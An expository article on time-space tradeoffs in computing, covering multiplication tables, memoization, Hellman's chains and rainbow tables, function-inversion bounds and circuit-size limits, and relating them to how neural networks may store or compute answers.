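# Computing versus storing: time-space tradeoffs as an account of memorization in neural networks

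## The basic terms of computing and storing

A time-space tradeoff lets a machine answer a question in fewer steps by storing more data, or store less data by taking more steps. A program that needs the sine of an angle can calculate it from a formula each time or look it up in a table prepared beforehand, which uses more memory but takes fewer steps. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much time, memory and hardware a problem requires, studies the limits of such tradeoffs. The same ideas apply to neural networks, because a trained network also stores many numbers and takes a limited number of steps to produce an answer. It is often hard to tell from a network's outputs alone whether it computes an answer or retrieves it.

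### Functions, algorithms and tables

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. Multiplication, for example, is a function that assigns 4,042 to the pair 47 and 86. The definition doesn't specify how to find the output. The input length, written n, is the number of symbols in the input, so a pair of two-digit numbers has an input length of four decimal digits.

An algorithm is a fixed finite procedure that computes the output for inputs of any length. A lookup table stores the output for each input, so answering means finding the right entry. Any function on inputs of a fixed length has such a table, with 2ⁿ rows for inputs of n bits and 10ⁿ rows for inputs of n decimal digits. The textbook chapter *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (2019) illustrates this with a function of four bits, whose table has sixteen rows.

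Precomputation is the work done before any question arrives. It produces the stored table, which is the data the machine keeps between questions. Programs can also save each answer the first time they compute it, which programmers call memoization. Query time is the number of steps the machine takes after a question arrives. *Complexity of Linear Operators* (2018) gives preprocessing time and query time as a pair for a machine that holds a list of n numbers and must report, for example, the smallest one between two given positions. The machine can scan the whole stretch for every question, which needs no preprocessing, or it can compute the answers to all possible questions in advance. A mixed method takes preprocessing time proportional to n and then about log n steps per question.

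### One product, four methods

In the 47 × 86 example, the largest table holds the product of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. It has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, and finding the answer takes one lookup.

Schoolbook multiplication requires storing only the 100 products of one-digit numbers. Multiplying 47 by 86 uses four of them: 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and 4 × 8 = 32. The digits are then added column by column, with carrying. The tens column, for instance, is 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, so one writes 4 and carries 1. If each lookup and each addition of a digit to a column's total counts as one step, the multiplication takes four lookups and six additions, or ten steps.

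Repeated addition stores no products. To multiply 47 by 86, the machine starts from zero and adds 47 eighty-six times. In the worst case it makes 99 additions, each on whole numbers rather than single digits.

People who calculated by hand in the nineteenth century could also multiply using a printed table of quarter squares (x²/4, rounded down), a method that falls between the full table and schoolbook multiplication. Antoine Voisin published one such table in 1817 that ran to 1,000. The product of two numbers equals the quarter square of their sum minus the quarter square of their difference. For 47 and 86, the sum is 133 and the difference is 39; the table gives 4,422 and 380, and subtraction gives 4,042. Multiplying two-digit numbers this way requires 199 entries and five steps.

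| Digits in each number | Full table | Quarter squares | Schoolbook | Repeated addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 entries, 1 step | 199 entries, 5 steps | 100 entries, up to 10 steps | no entries, up to 99 additions |
| 3 | 1,000,000 entries, 1 step | 1,999 entries, 5 steps | 100 entries, up to 25 steps | no entries, up to 999 additions |
| 4 | 100,000,000 entries, 1 step | 19,999 entries, 5 steps | 100 entries, up to 46 steps | no entries, up to 9,999 additions |

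Each extra digit multiplies the size of the full table by 100 and the worst case of repeated addition by about ten. For numbers of d digits, the schoolbook method takes only d² lookups and at most 2d² − 2 digit additions, and its table stays at 100 entries. The same instructions also work for longer products such as 123 × 456, which the 10,000-entry table does not contain. This is why the schoolbook method counts as an algorithm even though it consults a table at every step.

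Filling the full table also takes computation, which the query time does not include. A simple method computes each product from its neighbour, since x × y is x × (y − 1) plus x. This takes one addition per entry, except that entries with y = 0 need none, so the two-digit table takes 9,900 additions. Repeated addition averages 49.5 additions per question if all pairs are equally likely, so after 200 questions it has used as many additions as filling the table.

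Grandjean and Jachiet (2025), in *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class*, use this same rule to fill a table and turn the schoolbook mixture of lookup and calculation into a general result. Their machine builds its tables in an off-line phase and answers questions in an on-line phase. Given a reference number N, it writes numbers in a base close to √N, so even a number as large as N³ has only about six digits. It fills a table of one-digit products in that base, which has roughly N entries, and then multiplies by lookup and carrying. The on-line phase takes constant time, meaning the number of steps stays within a fixed limit however large N becomes.

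Grandjean and Jachiet prove that no constant-time method for multiplication exists if addition is the machine's only arithmetic operation and the table grows more slowly than every power of N. In their proof, any number the machine holds after k steps of adding has the form ax + by + c, where a and b are at most 2ᵏ and c is a sum of at most 2ᵏ stored numbers. A small table allows few such formulas, so if a constant-time method existed, one formula would have to give the right product for more than N^(3/4) of the roughly N pairs of numbers below √N. But a formula of this form can agree with x × y on at most about 2√N of those pairs, which is far fewer when N is large.

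They also show that storage cannot entirely replace computing. Each memory cell's address is a single number, so the machine must combine two numbers into one address before it can look up their result. For 47 and 86, it can compute 100 × 47 + 86 and read cell 4,786. If every operation acts on only one number at a time, such as adding 1 or subtracting 1, the machine cannot add two arbitrary numbers in constant time, no matter what tables it has prepared or how long it spent preparing them.

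### Two meanings of "space"

The word "space" in "time-space tradeoff" can mean either the stored table or working space, which is the scratch memory that a machine uses while answering one question and then erases. Switching between these meanings leads to errors in arguments about networks.

The literature uses "space" for both stored data and scratch memory. In *Lower Bounds for Function Inversion with Quantum Advice* (2019), S is the number of bits in a string prepared in advance, and T is the running time after the question arrives. *Data Structures Lower Bounds and Popular Conjectures* (2021) also measures space by the length of the stored string. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) instead concerns scratch memory. It shows that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard abstract model of a computer, has an equivalent that uses memory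 of order √(t log t).

The multiplication methods show that the size of a stored table and the working space have little to do with each other. The full table for two-digit numbers takes about 40,000 digits to store and the schoolbook table about 200, while repeated addition uses no table. Yet all three methods need fewer than twenty digits of working space: a four-digit address for the full table, a few partial products and a carry for the schoolbook method, and a running total and a counter for repeated addition. Williams's theorem limits working space and has no bearing on how large a table must be to make an answer quick, so we cannot infer from it that a network with few parameters can stand in for a long computation.

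In one of their proofs, Grandjean and Jachiet explicitly separate stored data from working memory. The memory filled during preprocessing becomes read-only, and all later work uses a fixed number of scratch registers. A trained network in ordinary use has the same division.

### Circuits

Counting steps on a single processor is a poor way to measure computation in neural networks, which do much of their work in parallel. Complexity theorists instead use circuits, which are networks of simple gates with a fixed input length. In Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), each gate computes AND, OR or NOT on bits, and the wires never loop back. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, and therefore the number of steps that must happen in order. Its width is how much it computes in parallel at one level. *Pause Tokens Strictly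 Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) treats depth as roughly the time a parallel computation takes and width as the resources it needs at each level.

A table can be implemented as a shallow circuit. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that a circuit of depth 3 with at most (2ᶜ + c + 1) × d gates can compute any function from c bits to d bits. The first level has NOT gates that negate the input bits. The second has an AND gate for each possible c-bit input, which outputs 1 only for that input. The third has an OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. If they could take only two, the depth would have to grow with c.

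In binary, a number up to 99 takes seven bits, so the product of two such numbers is a function from 14 bits to 14 bits. The formula allows about 230,000 gates, but 16,412 are enough if all the output bits share one set of AND gates. The schoolbook method uses 49 one-bit products and six additions of seven-bit numbers. *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* gives nine NAND gates (an AND followed by a NOT) per bit of addition. With two NAND gates per product, the schoolbook circuit has 476 gates in total. These gates form chains dozens of gates long because each addition depends on carries. For four-digit numbers, the table circuit has more than 268 million AND gates and still has depth 3, while the schoolbook circuit has about 2,000 gates and is deeper.

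Shallow circuits need not be tables, however. They can also implement parallel algorithms, which take few sequential steps because they do much of the work simultaneously. Arora and Barak give addition as an example. The school method adds two n-digit numbers from right to left, so it takes about n steps to reach the leftmost digit. A method called carry lookahead assigns a processor to each position and computes all the carries in about log n steps. It stores no sums of long numbers and works for inputs of any length.

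A circuit has a fixed input length, so handling inputs of all lengths takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Complexity theorists call such a family non-uniform when no single procedure is required to produce all its members. The circuit for length 14 may then contain data unrelated to the circuit for length 15. Arora and Barak prove that circuits of polynomial size (at most some fixed power of the input length n) can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with an "advice" string of polynomial length. The advice is data stored in advance, like a table, and prepared separately for each input length.

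### A neural network in the same terms

A neural network computes its output in layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to each sum, and passes the new values to the next layer. The stored numbers, called parameters, are the network's stored table. The layers are ordered steps, since no layer can start before the previous one has finished. The number of units in a layer measures width. The values passed between layers are working space. Training, which adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples, is precomputation. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, corresponds to the query.

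Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of the limits of these models, notes that they commonly run with a constant number of layers. He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) that a longer input therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper. The number of sequential steps increases only when the model writes a token and reads it back as part of its input, so a model that writes T tokens makes T forward passes in sequence.

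In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a circuit of threshold gates can simulate a transformer with d layers if the model's internal numbers have a precision of order log n bits, where n is the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth is 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d, which does not depend on n. Here d⊕ is the constant depth of a circuit that sums a list of numbers.

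The comparison between parameters and a table is looser in two respects. First, a lookup reads one cell, whereas a standard network uses nearly all its parameters in every forward pass. Adding parameters therefore adds total work even where it adds no sequential steps, so for networks it matters whether "time" means total work or the number of sequential steps. Second, the precomputation differs. The rule that fills a multiplication table produces a correct entry every time, and its author knows what each cell contains, whereas training only pushes the outputs towards the examples. A network that multiplies all two-digit numbers correctly might store about 10,000 separate answers, the hundred single-digit products and a way of carrying, or some of each, and its outputs on those 10,000 questions would be the same in every case.

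A transformer has a fixed number of layers and may have billions of parameters, so it can store a lot but perform few steps in sequence. Does this make it more likely to learn table-like solutions, or can it also keep the number of sequential steps low by using parallel algorithms? The schoolbook method contains a table, and any table can be written as a circuit. Does the tradeoff between time and storage therefore remove the distinction between an algorithm and a lookup table, or does counting entries and steps make the distinction clearer?

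## How tables made in advance buy speed

A full table for a problem with N possible inputs has N entries, and a machine with no table may have to try all N inputs. Most practical methods store less than a full table and do some work for each question. Some store answers that come up repeatedly, some store answers to every small piece of a problem, and others store only the end points of a long computation, which the machine can redo when necessary.

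### Saving answers that come up again

Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence, described memoization in 1968 as "memo functions". The usual example is the Fibonacci sequence, which starts with 0 and 1, and where every later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that directly follows this definition finds the 30th number by calling itself for the 29th and the 28th, and each of those calls makes two more. It makes 2,692,537 calls, nearly all of which repeat earlier work. It works out the 28th number twice, the 27th three times and the 10th 10,946 times.

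The memoized version saves each result the first time it computes it. It stores 31 values, from the 0th number to the 30th, and makes 59 calls, 28 of which look up a saved result.

A table saves work only when a program needs the same result more than once. A program that computes 5! (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by way of 4!, 3! and so on computes each factorial once, so a table saves nothing the first time. If the program keeps the table, it can later find 3! with one lookup and 7! with only two more multiplications. The Fibonacci program doesn't need all 31 entries, because a loop that stores only the latest two numbers does the same 29 additions.

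### Tabulating every small block

Memoization stores answers only for the inputs that arise. The "Four Russians" method instead computes a table of answers for every possible input of some small size, then combines those answers to solve the larger problem. The name comes from a 1970 paper by Arlazarov, Dinic, Kronrod and Faradzhev on multiplying Boolean matrices, which are grids of 0s and 1s.

Suppose two grids of 0s and 1s, A and B, each have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. To find one row of the product, the machine reads the matching row of A. For each column of that row that holds a 1, it takes the row of B with the same number, and it combines all the rows it takes with OR. A row of A may hold a 1 in every column, so the whole product can take 1,024 × 1,024, or about 1.05 million, row combinations.

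The Four Russians method cuts each row of A into 128 blocks of eight bits. Each block selects some of eight particular rows of B, so it has only 2⁸ = 256 possible selections. The method computes the results for all 256 in advance and stores them in a table. Each result takes at most one combination, because it adds one row to a smaller selection already in the table, so filling the 128 tables takes at most 32,768 combinations. Each row of A then needs 128 lookups and combinations, or 131,072 for all 1,024 rows. The total is at most 163,840 combinations, less than a sixth of what the direct method needs.

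Larger blocks soon stop reducing the total work. Blocks of 16 bits halve the number of lookups, but each of the 64 tables then has 65,536 entries, and filling them takes about 4.2 million combinations, four times as many as using no table. A table for blocks of b bits has 2ᵇ entries, so a block length near log n keeps each table to about n entries and reduces the work by a factor of about log n. Grandjean and Jachiet likewise chose a base near √N because larger digits would make the table of digit products too big.

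### Storing only the ends of a chain

Blocks help when a problem can be split into pieces. Cryptographers design functions that can't be split this way, so that computing the output from the input is easy but finding an input for a given output is hard. For instance, if an attacker knows a message and its encrypted form, the unknown key is the input and the encrypted text is the output. The attacker can try all N possible keys, or prepare a table with N entries and look the key up. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a method between these extremes.

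A small function shows how it works. For x from 1 to 16, let f(x) be the remainder of 5ˣ after division by 17. Applying f over and over, starting from 1, gives

1 → 5 → 14 → 15 → 7 → 10 → 9 → 12 → 4 → 13 → 3 → 6 → 2 → 8 → 16 → 1.

This visits every number except 11, which f maps to itself and which needs its own entry. The precomputation cuts the sequence into three chains of five steps and stores only the start and end of each: (1, 10), (10, 3) and (3, 1). To find the x for which f(x) = 4, the machine applies f to 4 and gets 13, then applies f again and gets 3, the end of the chain that starts at 10. It then recomputes that chain from 10, getting 9, 12 and 4. The answer is 12, the number before 4, and the search took five applications of f.

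This function is a permutation, meaning that no two inputs share an output, so its chains never merge. For a permutation of N numbers, N/t stored pairs are enough to answer any question in about t steps.

Most functions give some outputs more than once, which causes chains to merge. Once two chains reach the same value, they cover the same numbers from there on. Suppose a table has m chains of t steps and covers about mt numbers. Each step of a new chain lands on a covered number with probability about mt/N, so the chain averages about mt²/N such hits over its length. Once mt² reaches N, new chains mostly retrace old ones. At that point the table covers only mt = N/t numbers, or 1/t of the total.

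Hellman's solution is to build t separate tables, each with its own slightly altered version of f, such as one that rearranges the bits of the output. Chains in different tables can then pass through the same number without merging. The costs follow directly:

- Precomputation takes t tables × m chains × t steps = mt² = N steps.
- Memory, M, is t tables × m chains = mt pairs.
- Query time, T, is t tables × t steps = t².

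So TM² = t² × m²t² = (mt²)² = N², which means doubling the memory cuts the query time to a quarter. If m and t both equal the cube root of N, memory and time are both N^(2/3). For N = 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, that means 4,096 tables of 4,096 chains, each 4,096 steps long. The tables store 2²⁴ pairs, or about 17 million, and a query takes about the same number of steps.

| Method, for N = 2³⁶ | Stored entries | Total steps per question | Steps that must happen in order |
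|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | none | up to 2³⁶ | 1 |
| Hellman, chains of 2¹² steps | 2²⁴ | about 2²⁴ | about 2¹² |
| Hellman, chains of 2⁹ steps | 2²⁷ | about 2¹⁸ | about 2⁹ |
| Full table | 2³⁶ | 1 | 1 |

The last column assumes a machine with as many processors as it can use. Exhaustive search then takes one step, because every processor can try a different key. Hellman's tables can also be searched in parallel, but each value in a chain depends on the one before. Since M = mt = N/t, reducing storage by a factor of t takes t sequential steps. A machine limited to ten sequential steps therefore needs a table about a tenth as large as the full one, however many processors it has, unless it uses something close to exhaustive search.

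The formula leaves out some of the method's drawbacks. The method is probabilistic because the tables miss some inputs. It also produces false alarms when the machine's chain merges with a stored one and reaches the same end point. The machine then recomputes the stored chain without finding the answer. Precomputation takes N steps, as many as trying every key, so it makes sense only for someone with many keys to find. On that basis, Hellman estimated that breaking the Data Encryption Standard, then the US government's cipher, should cost between $1 and $100 per key.

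### Rainbow tables and passwords

Websites and operating systems usually store a hash of each password, which is the output of a scrambling function that is hard to reverse. Someone who steals the hashes can try to recover the passwords with Hellman's chains. Because a hash isn't a possible password, each step also needs a reduction function, which turns the hash into a new candidate password rather than recovering the original. Each table in Hellman's scheme uses a single reduction function, so two chains in the same table merge whenever they reach the same password, even if they reach it at different steps.

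In 2003 the Swiss cryptographer Philippe Oechslin proposed using a different reduction function in each column of the table, where each column is one step along the chains. If two chains reach the same password in different columns, different functions act on it next and the chains separate. They merge only if they reach the same password in the same column. They then have the same end point, so whoever builds the table can spot and discard the duplicate. One large table can therefore replace Hellman's t small ones. Oechslin called it a rainbow table, after a picture in which each reduction function had its own colour.

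To look up a hash in a rainbow table, the machine tries every column, because the hash could belong to any of them. It starts with the last column, applying the last reduction function and checking the result against the end points. The second-to-last column takes one more step, and so on back to the first. For chains of t steps, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, or about t²/2 steps, compared with t² for Hellman's tables. The number of end points to look up falls much further, from t² to t. With chains of 4,096 steps, that is 4,096 lookups instead of nearly 17 million.

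Oechslin tested the idea on Windows passwords. According to his result, as quoted by the password-security project Openwall, a program using 1.4 gigabytes of tables cracked 99.9% of alphanumeric password hashes, out of 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) possibilities, in 13.6 seconds. The best earlier variant of Hellman's method took 101 seconds. A full table would have needed an entry for every possible password, whereas these tables used less than a tenth of a bit per password.

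Salting defeats such tables by adding a random string, the salt, to each password before hashing it. The system stores the salt openly next to the hash. Each salt in effect produces a different function, and a rainbow table works only for the function it was built for. Old Unix systems used 12-bit salts, so an attacker needed 4,096 tables to cover them all, which was difficult but possible. Modern systems use 128-bit salts, and nobody can build 2¹²⁸ tables. An attacker who steals the file can read the salts and guess passwords one at a time, but can't compute the tables in advance. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, count rainbow tables among the reasons salting became standard practice.

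Even without salt, a table isn't always the quickest way to crack passwords. Openwall points out that each hash needs its own search through the table, whereas an attacker with a very large collection of unsalted hashes can hash each candidate password once and compare the result with all of them. With 2³⁶ passwords and chains of 4,096 steps, a search takes about 2²³ steps, so trying every password takes less computation once there are more than about 8,000 hashes to crack.

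### How much better a table could be

Hellman's formula holds for functions whose outputs look random. It can fail when a large share of all inputs lead to the same output, because chains keep reaching that output and merging. In 1991, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor found a method that works for every function. It first stores a long list of randomly chosen inputs with their outputs, which will almost certainly include any output that occurs very often. It then builds chains on a version of the function that avoids the outputs on the list. The resulting tradeoff, TS³ = N³, is worse than Hellman's. Here S is the number of stored bits, and this formula and those below leave out factors of log N. When time and storage are equal, each is N^(3/4), compared with N^(2/3) for Hellman's method. For N = 2³⁶, that is 2²⁷ rather than 2²⁴.

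Thirty years later, Golovnev, Guo and colleagues made the first improvement on this, in *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion*, for cases where storage is scarcer than time. Instead of storing the list of samples, their machine generates it afresh for each question from random numbers shared with the precomputation, so the list can be as long as the query time allows. For N = 2³⁶ and 2²⁴ stored bits, Fiat and Naor's formula gives 2³⁶ steps, no better than trying every input, and the new one gives 2³⁰. The list now takes up working space. The usual accounting ignores this, but *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) notes that it can be seen as a disadvantage.

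Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that no method can make S × T smaller than about N. Chains reach this limit for permutations, as in the example with 5ˣ. For functions in general, Yao's bound allows S = T = N^(1/2), but the best known method for random functions needs S = T = N^(2/3). *The Function-Inversion Problem* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2019) applies these figures to AES-128, a widely used cipher with 128-bit keys. Hellman's method would need a table of about 2⁸⁶ bits and as many steps, far beyond any realistic attacker. A method that reached Yao's limit would need 2⁶⁴ of each, which the paper calls an alarmingly narrow margin. It also reports a result by Barkan, Biham and Shamir that no method of Hellman's general type can do better than his formula, so an improvement would need a new kind of method.

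Nobody has raised Yao's bound, and Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan trace the difficulty to that of proving limits on circuits. Suppose a circuit receives the complete list of a function's outputs and inverts the function everywhere, with a size proportional to the length of that list and a depth proportional to its logarithm. Leslie Valiant proved in the 1970s that one can cut a small share of the wires in such a circuit so that each output depends only on the cut wires and a few of the inputs. Storing the values on the cut wires in advance, and reading the few inputs when a question arrives, turns the circuit into a table method. A proof that no such table method exists would therefore also prove that no such circuit exists, which complexity theorists had been trying to show for explicit functions since the 1970s. Any improvement on Yao's bound would also give new results about circuits of depth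 two with arbitrary gates. An OpenAI model has since proved a lower bound for general circuits by another route, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, but this doesn't raise Yao's bound, because a lower bound for table methods implies one for circuits and not the reverse.

In 2026, Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul gave the first method that reaches Yao's limit for arbitrary functions, though only for very short query times. They choose in advance, for each output, which of several scrambling functions the chain should apply next, so that no two chains overlap. One set of chains is then enough, and a search takes about t steps instead of t². Storing the choices takes about log log N bits per output, which cancels the saving once t exceeds roughly log N / log log N, or about seven for N = 2³⁶. The method therefore doesn't help code-breakers, who need tables thousands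 of times smaller than the full one. It helps programmers who already store a large function and want to search it backwards without doubling their storage, and they can change individual entries without rebuilding the table.

*Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster method for a variant in which the machine must find every input that gives a certain output. If there are k such inputs, the earlier general method took (N/S)³ × (k + 1) steps, and the new one takes (N/S)³ + (N/S)² × k. For N = 2³⁶, S = 2³⁰ and k = 1,024, the formulas give about 269 million steps and 4.5 million. One application is to prepare a list of numbers so that a machine can quickly find all pairs with a given sum. The function to invert takes two positions in the list and returns the sum of the numbers there. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*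 (2026) also builds a data structure with Fiat and Naor's tables, a technique from code-breaking.

Circuits can also have precomputed tables built into them. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams adapted Fiat and Naor's construction to data compression, where the task is to find the shortest description from which a given program can reproduce a string. If the shortest description has ℓ bits, brute force tries about 2^ℓ candidates. Their circuits have size about 2^(4ℓ/5), times a factor for running the program. For a 100-bit description, 2^(4ℓ/5) is about a million times smaller than 2^ℓ. The table is part of the circuit's wiring, and the gates do the remaining search.

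All the good methods evaluate the function in sequence, because each evaluation depends on the result of the last. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan asked whether a machine could instead choose all its evaluations at once, which would suit hardware with many processors, and they suspected that it could gain very little. Golovnev and colleagues found some gain, with a method that stores about N × log(N/T) bits, compared with N × log N for the full table. Even to cut the search to a sixteenth of an exhaustive one, their method has to store several bits for every possible input. They also proved that no method can do much better if it simply guesses a set of inputs and checks them all in parallel. It is not known whether cleverer parallel methods exist.

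These limits apply to machines that can evaluate the function but have no information about its inner structure. The schoolbook method of multiplication needs only 100 entries because it uses the structure of multiplication. If a function has no usable regularity, the only choices are those in the table above: store almost everything, search almost everything, or take many steps in sequence.

### Recomputing to save working space

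A machine can also make the opposite trade, saving scratch memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, which takes more time. The best proven upper bound on the memory needed for a computation of t steps was about t / log t bits, and it stood for nearly 50 years, according to Scientific American. Williams's 2025 theorem lowered it to about √(t log t) for multitape Turing machines. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from 25 billion bits to about 6 million.

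Williams cuts the t-step computation into blocks of b steps. In b steps the machine can reach only about b cells on each tape, so about b bits are enough to record what a block does, and each record depends on only a few earlier ones. The dependencies form a tree with the final block at its root and about t/b levels below it. Keeping every record would take about t bits. A method that James Cook and Ian Mertz had developed for such trees needs only about b + (t/b) × log b bits. It recomputes records whenever they are needed, and it does its scratch work in memory that still holds other values, which it restores afterwards. Shorter blocks make each record smaller but the tree taller, and the two terms balance when b is about √(t log t). The method repeats a great deal of work, and its running time can grow exponentially with the memory used.

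The same technique evaluates a circuit of size s in nearly √s space, according to *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* in Communications of the ACM. It is not known whether the technique extends to general random-access machines, which, like ordinary computers, can jump to any memory cell in one step. If someone could replace the square root of t with every smaller positive power of t, that would prove that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory can't be solved in any reasonable time, which is one of the main unproved conjectures of complexity theory.

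Nye (2025), in *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression*, announced a proof that removed the logarithm from Williams's bound, but later withdrew the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its internal models that improves on the square root for a simpler machine, one with a single tape. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as a simulation of these machines in space that grows roughly as the two-fifths power of the running time. Theorists had known a square-root bound for them since the 1960s. For a trillion steps, the new exponent lowers the memory from about a million bits to about 63,000, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Like Williams's theorem, this result concerns working space, not stored tables.

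## How large a circuit must be when no shortcut exists

The attacker in Hellman's scheme can evaluate a function but knows nothing about its inner structure. A circuit designer has more freedom, and can inspect the function's whole table and choose every gate to suit it. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that for almost every function this freedom helps very little.

### Shannon's count

A yes-or-no function of n bits can be written as a table of 2ⁿ rows, each with one output bit. Each output can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. That gives 16 functions for two input bits, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five. For 20 input bits, the table has 1,048,576 rows, and the number of functions has 315,653 digits.

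There are far fewer small circuits than functions of 20 bits. Suppose every gate takes two inputs and can compute any of the 16 functions of two bits. A circuit can then be described by listing each gate's type, which takes four bits, and the two places its inputs come from. If the circuit has at most 32,768 inputs and gates in total, 15 bits identify each place. Each gate therefore takes 34 bits, and a circuit of 30,840 gates takes 1,048,560 bits. So there are at most 2^1,048,560 circuits of this size, and together they compute at most one in 65,536 of the functions of 20 bits. This count also covers smaller circuits, since they can be padded with unused gates.

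The true threshold is higher because many of these descriptions give the same circuit. Renumbering the gates or swapping a gate's two sources changes the description but not the function. Counting each circuit once raises the figure to about 52,000 gates, and almost every function of 20 bits needs at least that many. In general, a circuit of s gates takes about s log s bits to describe. For there to be as many circuits as functions of n bits, this description must be about 2ⁿ bits long, so s must be about 2ⁿ/n, which is 52,429 for n = 20.

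Describing a gate takes more than one bit, so a circuit of 52,000 gates is not twenty times smaller than a table of 1,048,576 bits. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) restates Shannon's argument in terms of data compression and divides the length of the circuit's description by the length of the table. At 2ⁿ/n gates the ratio is 1 − (log n)/n, which is 78% for n = 20 and 99% for n = 1,000, so the circuit's wiring contains nearly as much information as the table.

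### Lupanov's construction

Shannon's count does not show whether 2ⁿ/n gates are enough. A circuit that copies the table directly needs many more. For a typical function of 20 bits, half the rows output 1, and each of those rows takes one AND gate and one OR gate, so the circuit needs about a million gates.

In 1958 the Soviet mathematician Oleg Lupanov found a way to handle many rows of the table at once. For n = 20, the table can be arranged as a grid in which the first six input bits choose one of 64 rows and the other fourteen choose one of 16,384 columns. The grid is then cut into six horizontal strips, each ten or eleven rows high. Within a strip, each column is a pattern of at most eleven bits. There are at most 2,048 such patterns, so each pattern that occurs is shared by at least eight columns on average.

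The circuit treats all the columns with the same pattern as one. It joins their signals with OR gates to produce a signal that is 1 when the chosen column has that pattern. It then combines this with a second signal, which is 1 when the pattern has a 1 in the chosen row. Most of the gates join columns, with one gate per column in each strip, so each of these gates handles about eleven table entries instead of one. The whole circuit has about 135,000 gates.

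That is still two and a half times Shannon's figure. With longer inputs, the strips can be nearly n rows high before there are too many patterns, and Lupanov proved that the size then approaches 2ⁿ/n for every function. Shannon's lower limit and Lupanov's upper limit therefore converge as n grows.

### What a small circuit requires

For almost all functions, the smallest circuit is little more than the table in another form. The same is true of programs, even with unlimited running time. Fewer than one function in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than its table, because there are too few short programs. Since a computation of t steps can be converted into a circuit with not many more than t gates, a function that needs 2ⁿ/n gates has no fast algorithm.

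A function with a small circuit must therefore have some regularity that the circuit uses. The parity function, which is 1 when the input has an odd number of 1s, needs 19 gates for 20 bits. The schoolbook circuit for multiplying two seven-bit numbers needs 238 gates of this kind, while almost every function from 14 bits to 14 bits needs more than 12,000.

A function can also be partly regular. For example, it might agree with parity on all but 1,000 of the 1,048,576 inputs, with the exceptions chosen at random. A circuit can compute parity, recognise the exceptions and reverse the answer for them, using about 4,200 gates in total. This circuit combines a rule with a list of exceptions. Nearly all of its gates handle the exceptions, so its size depends mostly on how many there are.

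Shannon's theorem gives equal weight to every function, including the vast majority that nobody would want to compute, so it doesn't show whether a particular task such as translation or chess has a small circuit. Answering that requires studying the task itself, which theorists have found far harder than counting.

### Functions that someone can name

Anyone can make a hard function of 20 bits by tossing a coin 1,048,576 times and recording the results in a table. The function will almost certainly need about 52,000 gates, but the only way to specify it is to list every toss. Complexity theorists want an explicit function, which has a short definition. They usually also require that an algorithm can compute its answers, or at least check them, in polynomial time.

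A circuit whose output depends on all n inputs needs at least n − 1 gates, since each gate merges at most two signals into one. To prove stronger bounds, theorists mostly use gate elimination, which *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) calls the most successful technique for specific functions and unrestricted circuits. The first step is to fix one input to 0 or 1. Every gate fed by that input then has a constant on one side, so it reduces to a constant, a plain wire or a negation and can be removed. If the function's definition guarantees that some input always feeds at least two gates, even after other inputs have been fixed, then each step removes at least two gates, and the circuit must have at least about 2n.

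Cleverer choices remove only a fixed number of extra gates per step, so these proofs give lower bounds of a constant times n. Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, trace the constant from 2.5 to 3, which Norbert Blum reached in the 1980s. Find, Golovnev and colleagues (2016) got slightly past 3 more than thirty years later, in *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function*. Li and Yang then reached 3.1. In 2026 Mishra and Santhanam reported 3.5, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), and later 4. For circuits of constant depth, theorists had proved much larger bounds decades earlier.

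Yianni and Allahyar's own result is about 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied, where each clause joins three terms with "or". A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, but Yianni and Allahyar prove only that a circuit needs about 2.43 gates per input bit under their encoding of formulas as bits.

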